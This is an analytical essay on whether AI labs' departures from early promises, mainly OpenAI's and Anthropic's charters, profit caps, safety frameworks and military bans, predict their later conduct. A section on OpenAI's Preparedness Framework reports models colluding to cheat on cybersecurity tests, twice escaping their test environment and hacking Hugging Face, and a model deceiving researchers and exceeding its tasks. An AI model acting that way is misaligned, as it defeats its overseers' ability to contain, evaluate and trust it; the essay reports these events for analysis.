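# Do AI labs' past departures from founding commitments predict their future conduct?

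## What counts as a founding commitment, and what it means to depart from one

A few companies, usually called AI labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Several of them began with public promises to put safety first, share their research, limit what investors could earn, or keep their systems out of some military uses. The labs have since dropped or rewritten many of those promises. People who work for the labs, fund them or regulate them have to decide how much weight to give that history when they judge the next promise.

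Most of this history involves five labs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. The other two are Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk started in 2023. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* says the men behind the biggest labs often pitched themselves as safer and less greedy than earlier technology leaders.

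### Who relied on the promises

OpenAI used its stated commitments to attract recruits and, later, to reassure the public. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself, its founders described a goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Of that goal and the non-profit structure they wrote, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." They also named donors who had together committed $1 billion. Years later, *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited two of the company's promises, a safety clause in its Charter and a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that it had the right incentives.

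Regulators came to rely on the promises too, mostly through frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will test their most capable models for severe risks and what they will do about the results. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies then published their own, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that investors judging their exposure, businesses that build on the models and may inherit the liability, and campaign groups also rely on the frameworks. California can now fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is still legally unclear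 what would count as a violation.

### Sorting the commitments

A founding commitment is a promise about purpose, structure or limits on conduct that an organisation made at or near its start and used to win staff, money or trust. The category has no sharp boundary. Anthropic's policy came two years after the company was founded, and Google was about 25 years old when it made its safety promises to the White House in 2023. These later promises are still relevant because the same companies made them for much the same reasons and then had to operate under them.

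Commitments also vary in how strongly they are worded. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, Zhu (2026) defined commitments broadly, counting any statement that ties the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that they would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish, which is nearly impossible to break. They also made a promise that anyone can check, that OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

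Commitments come in roughly four forms, and the form goes a long way to settling who can change a promise and who would notice.

Some sit in a charter or a legal structure. OpenAI's non-profit status was one of these, and loosening it took a new kind of company, the "capped-profit" OpenAI LP of 2019, which OpenAI justified by the need to raise billions of dollars. The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 is a page of principles. In it the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means in the Charter highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.)

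Published policies such as the RSP are easier to change, because the company can rewrite them without outside approval. Promises to a government carry less weight than they appear to. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary White House commitments, including outside testing and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments.

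Assurances made in private conversation to recruits, investors or allies leave no text to check, so outsiders have no good way to settle disputes about them. In the LessWrong forum comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 essay on Anthropic's policy, one critic recalled challenging Anthropic employees over what the critic saw as a broken promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Many of the employees disputed this.

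The content of the promises falls under five heads:

- Purpose. OpenAI's mission statement belongs here. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, traced its rewordings, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, showed that the 2024 wording is a single sentence with no mention of safety.
- Profit, such as non-profit status or a cap on returns.
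- Openness, such as publishing research and sharing patents.
- Military use. Anthropic sought to keep its models out of mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon blacklisted it for this, Axios reported, and rivals accepted the terms that it had refused.
- Safety conditions, meaning promises to hold back a model unless certain safeguards are in place.

### Kinds of departure

A departure is any later act or rewrite that leaves a commitment weaker or unfulfilled. Departures can be evidence of quite different things about a company, but people tend to call them all broken promises.

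| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | The lab acts against a commitment that is still in force | Disputed: Anthropic advancing AI capabilities after, critics say, privately promising not to |
| Announced revision | The lab changes a commitment, and identifies and explains the change when making it | Anthropic giving up its promise to pause on its own, February 2026 |
| Silent revision | The lab changes a commitment, and its own account of the new version does not identify the change | OpenAI weakening a promise of outside access in its safety framework |
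| Non-fulfilment | The lab leaves the promised thing undone, with no rewrite | Companies that never showed they had secured their model weights |
| Structural change | The lab alters the legal form that held a commitment in place | OpenAI creating a capped-profit company, 2019 |

Stelling and colleagues found the companies' frameworks so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. Even precise wording does not always settle the question. In its October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The policy's changelog covers "the most notable changes", and Zhu counted 12 material changes, out of 79, that Anthropic's account did not identify even in general terms. One could call this a small breach on the policy's first day, or argue that the promise applied only from the next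 version onward.

Zhu classed a revision as silent if someone who read only the developer's own account of the new version would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the difference. Calling a revision silent implies nothing about motive, since whoever wrote the changelog may have had other changes in mind.

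A company can announce some changes in a rewrite and leave others unmentioned. In February 2026, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral promises. But Zhu found that the company's account did not identify 27 of the 86 material changes in that version, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Classifying each commitment separately is therefore more accurate, since labelling a whole document "transparent" or "quietly gutted" will usually be wrong.

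Non-fulfilment is the hardest kind of departure to establish. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 White House signatories a score of zero on securing model weights, but a zero means only that they did not find sufficient evidence in the company's own public documents up to the end of 2024. The companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence, and there are decent security reasons not to disclose how they guard against theft. It is therefore fairer to say we don't know whether these 11 companies kept the commitment than to say they broke it.

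### When the text permits the rewrite

The most debated case in the field raises the question of whether a company breaks its word when it amends a promise it had reserved the right to amend.

In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to make them safe. Changes to the policy required board approval, after consultation with an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also anticipated a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were racing toward catastrophe. The 2024 version had a broader escape clause, meaning wording that lets an organisation relax a commitment under stated conditions. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have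 to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own share, and press the US government to act.

Anthropic (2026) restructured the policy by ordinary amendment rather than under the escape clause. Its reasons were that tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The difference matters because Anthropic could use the escape clause only under a set condition and would take on an obligation by doing so, and neither limit applied to amendments.

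Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version and wrote the essay mentioned above, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said that it might. He wishes people would judge the changes on their merits. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Critics replying to the essay on LessWrong see this as a damaging admission, because a promise to pause under some condition isn't a real promise if the company can change the condition whenever it likes. One of them reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy did bind the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in such claims but was surprised at how few specifics anyone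 had offered about who promised what to whom.

Both sides can be right, since they are answering different questions. As far as anyone has shown, Anthropic followed the amendment procedure, so the rewrite was not a breach, but it was a departure because it weakened the pause commitment. Judging the company's honesty depends mostly on whether there was a breach and on what employees told people in private. The departure matters more for forecasting whether the next safety condition will survive once it becomes hard to keep.

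It is less clear whether OpenAI has departed from its assist clause. In April 2026 the company published five new principles, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, mentioned neither the Charter nor the promise to stop competing. He did expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems, which is a much looser idea. Euronews (2026) took the promise to be gone. By June OpenAI (2026) was presenting the five principles as the guide to its work, while the Charter remained on its website. If the principles replaced the Charter, OpenAI revised its commitment silently, despite Altman's promise in *Our principles* to be open about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change. If both documents stand, nothing has changed. OpenAI could settle the matter by stating whether the Charter still applies.

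### Three questions inside one

"Do past departures predict future conduct?" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The question can mean whether a particular lab will drop another commitment. If no commitment or date is specified, the answer is almost certainly yes for any lab. Zhu found nine published versions of Anthropic's policy in under three years, each with dozens of commitments, and the next revision will weaken some of them whatever the company's character. The question is interesting only when it is about a named commitment and a date. To answer it, one would want the lab's track record, meaning the full list of its commitments that were tested, both kept and dropped. One would also want to know what pressure the lab was under each time and whether the same people and rules are still in place.

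The question can also mean whether a lab's own record predicts its conduct better than the record of labs in general does. If every lab drops the same sort of promise when competition increases, knowing that OpenAI or Anthropic did so adds little to the base rate, which is how often comparable labs drop such promises. The useful evidence here compares labs under the same pressure at the same time. The Pentagon's terms allowed such a comparison, and the labs did not all respond alike, though this is one episode. The White House scores also differ widely, from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. But Wang and colleagues found that the six highest scorers were the six members of one industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so part of the spread may reflect the type of company, and all the scores depend on what the companies chose to publish.

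The last version of the question is which kinds of commitment are most at risk, whoever made them. Answering it requires sorting a lab's promises by form and content before looking at how they turned out, and then comparing them. Anthropic's own account suggests that promises may survive when a lab can carry them out alone at reasonable cost. The company put its third-level safeguards in place in May 2025 and reported that it could do so on those terms. It rewrote the requirements for higher levels, which it thought might be impossible to meet without collective action. One company's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence for this hypothesis, but other cases can test it.

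### The promises missing from the list

All three questions have the same problem. Critics and journalists compile lists of broken promises, which leave out the promises a lab kept and the ones that were never tested. Suppose two labs have each broken five promises, but six of the first lab's promises were tested and sixty of the second's were. Their lists would be the same length, even though the first lab broke five-sixths of its tested promises and the second broke one-twelfth.

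How Zhu's results look depends on the denominator. Across twelve pairs of successive framework versions, he traced about 536 commitments from the older text into the newer one. Around 230 were weakened, removed or moved to another document, about 76 were strengthened, and roughly 230 did not materially change. A critic can therefore accurately report that three quarters of the changes were for the worse, while a defender can accurately report that 57% of the commitments survived at full strength or better. Both figures combine very different revisions. A minor edit that xAI made over ten days in 2025 supplies 41 of the unchanged commitments, whereas only 9 of 69 came through Anthropic's 2026 rewrite unaltered. The figures also don't measure whether companies followed the commitments that stayed in the text.

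Untested promises need separate handling. Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment before reaching the capability levels where it expected the safeguards to become unachievable, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. The episode is evidence of how the company treats a promise it expects to become hard to keep, but not of what it does once keeping it is hard.

Lists of broken promises also penalise labs for making promises, since a lab that never promised anything would have a clean record. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on how much they commit the company to. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. Anthropic therefore has far more commitments it could break, and more whose breach an outsider could detect.

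## OpenAI's record from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI made its first public promises in December 2015, and most of them had been tested in some way by the end of 2026. Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, helped lead the company for nearly all of that time, so its history shows fairly well how one group of people treated its own promises as the stakes rose.

### From non-profit to capped profit

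As a non-profit, OpenAI aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Money did not look like a problem, because the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their donors' $1 billion over the next few years.

That forecast held for a little over three years. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and moved most of its employees into a new company, OpenAI LP, whose investors could earn a limited return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit. This was a loose cap, since someone who invested $10 million could collect $1 billion before the limit applied. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

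OpenAI also wrote rules to put its mission ahead of profit. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed paperwork accepting that the company's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.

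OpenAI announced this revision and explained it well, but the founders reserved more freedom than people tend to remember. They said they were "legally and personally" committed to the mission, but wrote of the structure that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". They also wrote that OpenAI was focusing on new technology rather than commercial products, and that they hoped to work out how to make a return only after creating safe AGI. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model the following year. It would be unfair to call this a broken promise, because the founders had been describing their current plans, but anyone who had relied on that description would have been wrong within about fifteen months.

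Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Its total investment had reached $13 billion by January 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

### The board uses its power

In November 2023 the non-profit's board tried to exercise the control that OpenAI had promised it. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever was chosen to tell Altman. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him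 left the board.

The board had the legal power described in 2019, but that power was of little use once the employees could leave together and a rich partner was ready to hire them. This counts against the idea that a mission-first legal structure is enough alone. The episode is a poor test of whether the directors would have put safety before profit, because they gave a lack of candour as their reason for the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to worries about product safety or the company's finances.

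### The plan to end non-profit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business, and the non-profit would own shares in it and do charitable work. OpenAI said it proposed this because investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares.

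Former employees, charities and Elon Musk objected to the plan. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had authority over the charity's assets and could have gone to court to stop it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control after all, and said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It still removed the profit cap, and completed the recapitalisation in October 2025.

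| Date | Who controls the business | What investors can earn |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | The non-profit, which has donors and no investors | Nothing |
| March 2019 | The non-profit's board | A capped return, at most 100 times the stake in the first round |
| December 2024 (plan) | A public benefit corporation, with the non-profit as a shareholder | No cap |
| May 2025 (revised plan) | The non-profit, through a public benefit corporation | No cap |
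| October 2025 (completed) | The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the corporation's directors | No cap |

The deal left Microsoft with about 27% of the shares and the Foundation with about 26%, plus a right to more if the shares rise steeply in value. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the deal, subject to conditions. When the corporation's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's safety committee can require the company to hold back a model. OpenAI must also notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

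OpenAI therefore partly restored one commitment and dropped another. Non-profit control may now be firmer than it was in 2019, because public officials have terms they can try to enforce. But largely the same people sat on the Foundation's and the corporation's boards after the deal, so the two boards are unlikely to disagree often.

OpenAI has removed the cap on returns. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had explained that the cap was meant to keep OpenAI from having an incentive to chase value without bound and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Altman argued in 2025 that a cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many strong companies in the field. His argument addresses the worry that one company would collect most of the world's wealth, but not the risk of dangerous releases, which competition would more likely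 increase than reduce.

OpenAI's changes to its mission statement have attracted as much attention as the cap, and probably deserve less. Gioino connects the disappearance of the word "safely" with the restructuring. But the one-sentence mission that Willison found in the 2024 version is almost word for word the mission sentence that OpenAI put in its Charter in 2018, which had no "safely" in it either. (The next sentence of the Charter does mention safe AGI.)

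The wording of OpenAI's 2015 announcement differs between two copies. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute that day, in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's site, the sentence now ends "as possible". OpenAI may have edited its page, or the institute may have received a different draft.

### Musk v. OpenAI

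Musk co-chaired OpenAI with Altman at the start, gave it tens of millions of dollars, and left the board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity, turned the charity into a business and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. His main legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

OpenAI argued that nobody had promised Musk it would remain a non-profit forever. It pointed to messages from 2017 in which Musk favoured a for-profit arm on condition that he controlled it, and it described the lawsuit as an attempt to hurt a competitor of xAI. Musk's lawyers relied partly on private notes from the same year, in which Brockman worried that it would be a lie to claim to be committed to the non-profit and then convert a few months later. OpenAI replied that the lawyers had quoted the notes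 out of context.

The trial ran from April to May 2026, and Musk lost because he had sued too late. Such time limits generally run from when a claimant knew, or should have known, about the harm, whether or not the claim has merit. Neither side can therefore cite the verdict as a finding on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

OpenAI's defence in court is more useful for forecasting than the verdict. OpenAI argued that its founding statements about structure created no permanent obligation. Defendants argue whatever will help them, so it would be a mistake to treat this as a confession. But it would be reasonable to assume that OpenAI's current statements about structure create no permanent obligation either, except where an attorney general or a contract makes them binding.

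### The promise to stop competing

The Charter's promise to stop competing covered only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A year later OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if that meant lower payouts to its investors, or none.

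OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. It came closest to using it during the 2023 crisis, when the directors who had dismissed Altman approached Anthropic about a merger, as The Information reported at the time. Anthropic declined, and most of those directors left the board within days. No public evidence shows that they were acting under the Charter.

The clause is also very hard to break, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI and is ahead of OpenAI. A company that believes it is in the lead, or distrusts its competitors, will never find the conditions met. Someone who thinks Anthropic met them by 2026 can fairly complain that OpenAI kept competing, but can't point to a breach that OpenAI would have to acknowledge.

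Altman's writing at the time may help explain why the April 2026 principles omit the promise. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes a blog post in which he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. The 2018 clause assumed that one project would reach AGI first and that the others should help it. If Altman now thinks that no project should get there alone, the clause has lost much of its purpose for him. This is an inference from his writing, and he did not give it as a reason for omitting the promise.

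### Publishing research

OpenAI became less open gradually, and it announced part of the change in advance. By 2018 it was still publishing most of its research but said it expected "safety and security concerns" to lead it to publish less.

The first test came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages over the next nine months. Altman now calls the worry misplaced but credits it with OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems step by step and learning from the results.

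In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its architecture and how the company had built the training data. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. In its Charter, OpenAI had given safety, but not competition, as a reason to publish less. This was still an announced revision, because OpenAI said in the report what it was leaving out and why.

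Some of the founders had never meant the openness to last. In March 2024, OpenAI published old emails to rebut Musk. In one of them, from January 2016, Sutskever told the other leaders that "it's totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer, though he thought that sharing everything was the right strategy for a while, partly for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever sent the email less than a month after an announcement that had presented openness to recruits as a feature of the organisation. The leaders had planned for something like the later secrecy from the beginning, so it was not a sign that OpenAI's values had decayed. Such a plan is arguably worse for trust than a change in values, and it makes the announcement a weaker guide to the leaders' intentions than it looked.

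OpenAI later restored a little of its earlier openness. In October 2024 it pledged to use its patents only defensively, with exceptions for parties that threaten or harm OpenAI or its users. This is close to its 2015 promise to share its patents, but with conditions. In August 2025 it released two language models whose weights anyone can download, its first since GPT-2.

### A fifth of the computing power

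In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge that came with it, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem, spread over four years. ("Compute" here means the specialised chips used to train and run models.)

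The team of about 25 people lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most of these sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start.

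OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of the models under development. In a letter to US senators that summer, reported by BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI said that it was still keeping the 20% promise and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

The original text partly supports that reply. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also defined the purpose as "superintelligence alignment". By the time of the letter, it had broadened this to safety in general, which includes a lot of ordinary work on current products, and it did not tell the senators about the change.

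OpenAI has never published the calculation that would show whether it has broken the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether 20% meant that share every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. A team receiving 5% a year as planned would also have reported getting nowhere near 20%. The four years do not run out until July 2027, and since the promise covers only the chips secured by July 2023, it becomes easier to keep as OpenAI's computing power grows. The refused requests and the closure of the team are better evidence than the percentage, because they show how OpenAI ranked this work when it had to choose, even if it eventually meets the pledge's literal terms.

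The episode also showed that any account of OpenAI's record compiled before mid-2024 lacked much of what former employees knew. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because departing staff had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known of the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never enforced it. OpenAI then promised not to enforce the agreements.

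### The military ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, OpenAI rewrote the policies, keeping a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons but removing the general ban on military use. It did not announce the removal and described the new page as clearer and more readable. Within days, after The Intercept noticed the deletion and a reporter asked about it, a spokesman explained that the company wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

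Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept she thought the new wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not work on weapons, narrowly defined. Later events supported her reading. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow the government unrestricted military use of its models, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT over it. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

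Of all OpenAI's departures, this one was the most useful for predicting what the company would do next. OpenAI removed an obstacle to military work and then, when a reporter asked, said that it wanted to pursue some national security projects. Those two facts were enough to predict that it would do such work, without a theory of the company's character.

### Rivals' releases and the Preparedness Framework

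OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for frontier safety sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI announced the clause in a separate paragraph of *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the new version. Fortune (2025) reported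 that the clause drew criticism.

Two of the conditions, though they look strict, get easier to meet as rivals become more careless. OpenAI would need almost no safeguards to be more protective than a competitor that has none. And once that competitor has raised the danger for everyone, any risk OpenAI adds will seem small by comparison. The Charter responded to the same fear of a race differently, by promising to stop competing and help the rival. The two don't strictly conflict, because the Charter's promise applies to careful rivals and the 2025 clause applies to reckless ones.

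The framework's strictest rules began to apply in August 2026. By then, groups of OpenAI's models had spent May and June colluding to cheat on cybersecurity tests and had twice broken out of their test environment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that staff missed the first escape for weeks and learned of the second only after the models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had also told OpenAI that it might have broken the law.

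On 7 August OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It delayed the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI, citing the framework, also slowed development and paused any internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). According to OpenAI, Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI launched the model later in September.

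This is probably the best example of OpenAI keeping a safety commitment to its own disadvantage, though its significance is limited. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI had said that it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but in August it slowed development and paused only part of its work. This may still have complied with the text, because OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and the halt applies only until the safeguards are specified. The delay was also short, since less than two months passed between the announcement and the launch. And with attorneys general and members of Congress watching, breaking the framework would have been unusually damaging for OpenAI, so the episode is little evidence of what it would do unobserved.

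A second case followed within weeks, on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned an October launch and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It is unclear whether any written commitment obliged OpenAI to hold the model back. If none did, the decision is evidence of caution but weaker evidence of whether OpenAI keeps its word. A model that deceives its users would also have been a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety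 reasons to withhold it.

### How far one company's history goes

OpenAI's record alone shows that legal control by a non-profit is not always enough to keep a company to its mission under pressure, and that a lab racing its rivals will sometimes hold back a finished model.

OpenAI's record is much less useful for identifying causes. The company seems to have dropped promises that it could change alone, such as the military ban, and kept or restored them when outsiders had leverage, as the attorneys general did over non-profit control. But that pattern rests on a handful of cases, and outside scrutiny, the danger of the models and the company's recent embarrassment were all unusually high when it made its release decisions in 2026, so nobody can tell from OpenAI alone which of these mattered.

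It is similarly hard to judge character from this record, because OpenAI's costs, revenue, competitors and influence all grew together between 2015 and 2026, under mostly the same leaders. If OpenAI dropped commitments because Altman and Brockman don't feel strongly bound by promises, the record is a good guide to their next decision but no guide to other labs. If any company needing that much money would have done the same, the record is useful for predicting other labs' conduct, and replacing OpenAI's leaders would change little. Both explanations fit these events about equally well. To tell them apart, we need a lab with different founders and similar pressures. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to start it.

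## Anthropic's record from 2021 to 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, previously led research at OpenAI, including the work on GPT-3. Anthropic soon needed money on the same scale as OpenAI and competed for the same customers. But the two companies are not independent cases, because Anthropic's founders brought some of OpenAI's habits with them and had watched OpenAI loosen its early promises before they wrote most of their own.

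### Staying behind the frontier

Anthropic's founders believed that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so studying those dangers required building such models. They also worried that building them would speed up other developers. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay probably hurt Anthropic commercially, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime and became the best-known AI company.

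A promise to be thoughtful is too vague to break easily, but several people heard something firmer in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a widely read writer on AI, reported coming away from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would build frontier models for research, sell access only to its second-best ones, and wait for a competitor to move before catching up. Nishad Singh, a former executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor, reportedly had the same impression, though that account is second-hand and comes from a critic of Anthropic.

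In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that it beat its competitors, including GPT-4, on most of the standard benchmarks. Another critic later raised Moskovitz's belief with a group of employees at a social event. The critic recalled some of them saying that staying behind had never been an explicit commitment, and might only have described the company's priorities a couple of years earlier. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in March 2024 that the company had once relied on thinking carefully about each release but now relied on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under this approach, he wrote, Anthropic would make commitments strict enough to keep it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then build and release whatever those commitments allowed.

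The employees are right that nobody has produced a written promise. But Moskovitz and Gwern had the same understanding, which makes it harder to blame one careless listener. A charitable reading may be that investors took a plan Amodei described to be a policy, an easy misunderstanding when one person is asking the other for money.

Anthropic released Opus without first telling the public that the plan had changed. According to Hubinger, the RSP now had to serve the purpose that the older restraint had served.

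### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Anthropic built the RSP on if-then promises. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its existing models needed ASL-2, more dangerous ones would need ASL-3, and it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic named capability thresholds, such as a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon.
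2. It tested its models at set intervals to see whether they were approaching a threshold.
3. A model that crossed one needed the matching safeguards, some against theft of the model's weights and some against misuse by customers.
4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would hold back the model and stop training more capable ones until they were.

The fourth step is the implied pause. GovAI infers it from Anthropic's description of the whole policy as a public promise to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

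Anthropic broadened the escape clause in 2024 but never used it. The clause originally covered only an emergency in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 wording covered any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so an ordinary competitor could meet the condition. The idea for the clause came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and developed the concept of these policies with Karnofsky in 2023. He recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that METR wanted any company using the clause to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

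### Small breaches and early edits

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had not followed it to the letter. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some specified test tasks without amending the policy, although the wording was ambiguous. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one field it had not designed the tests to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

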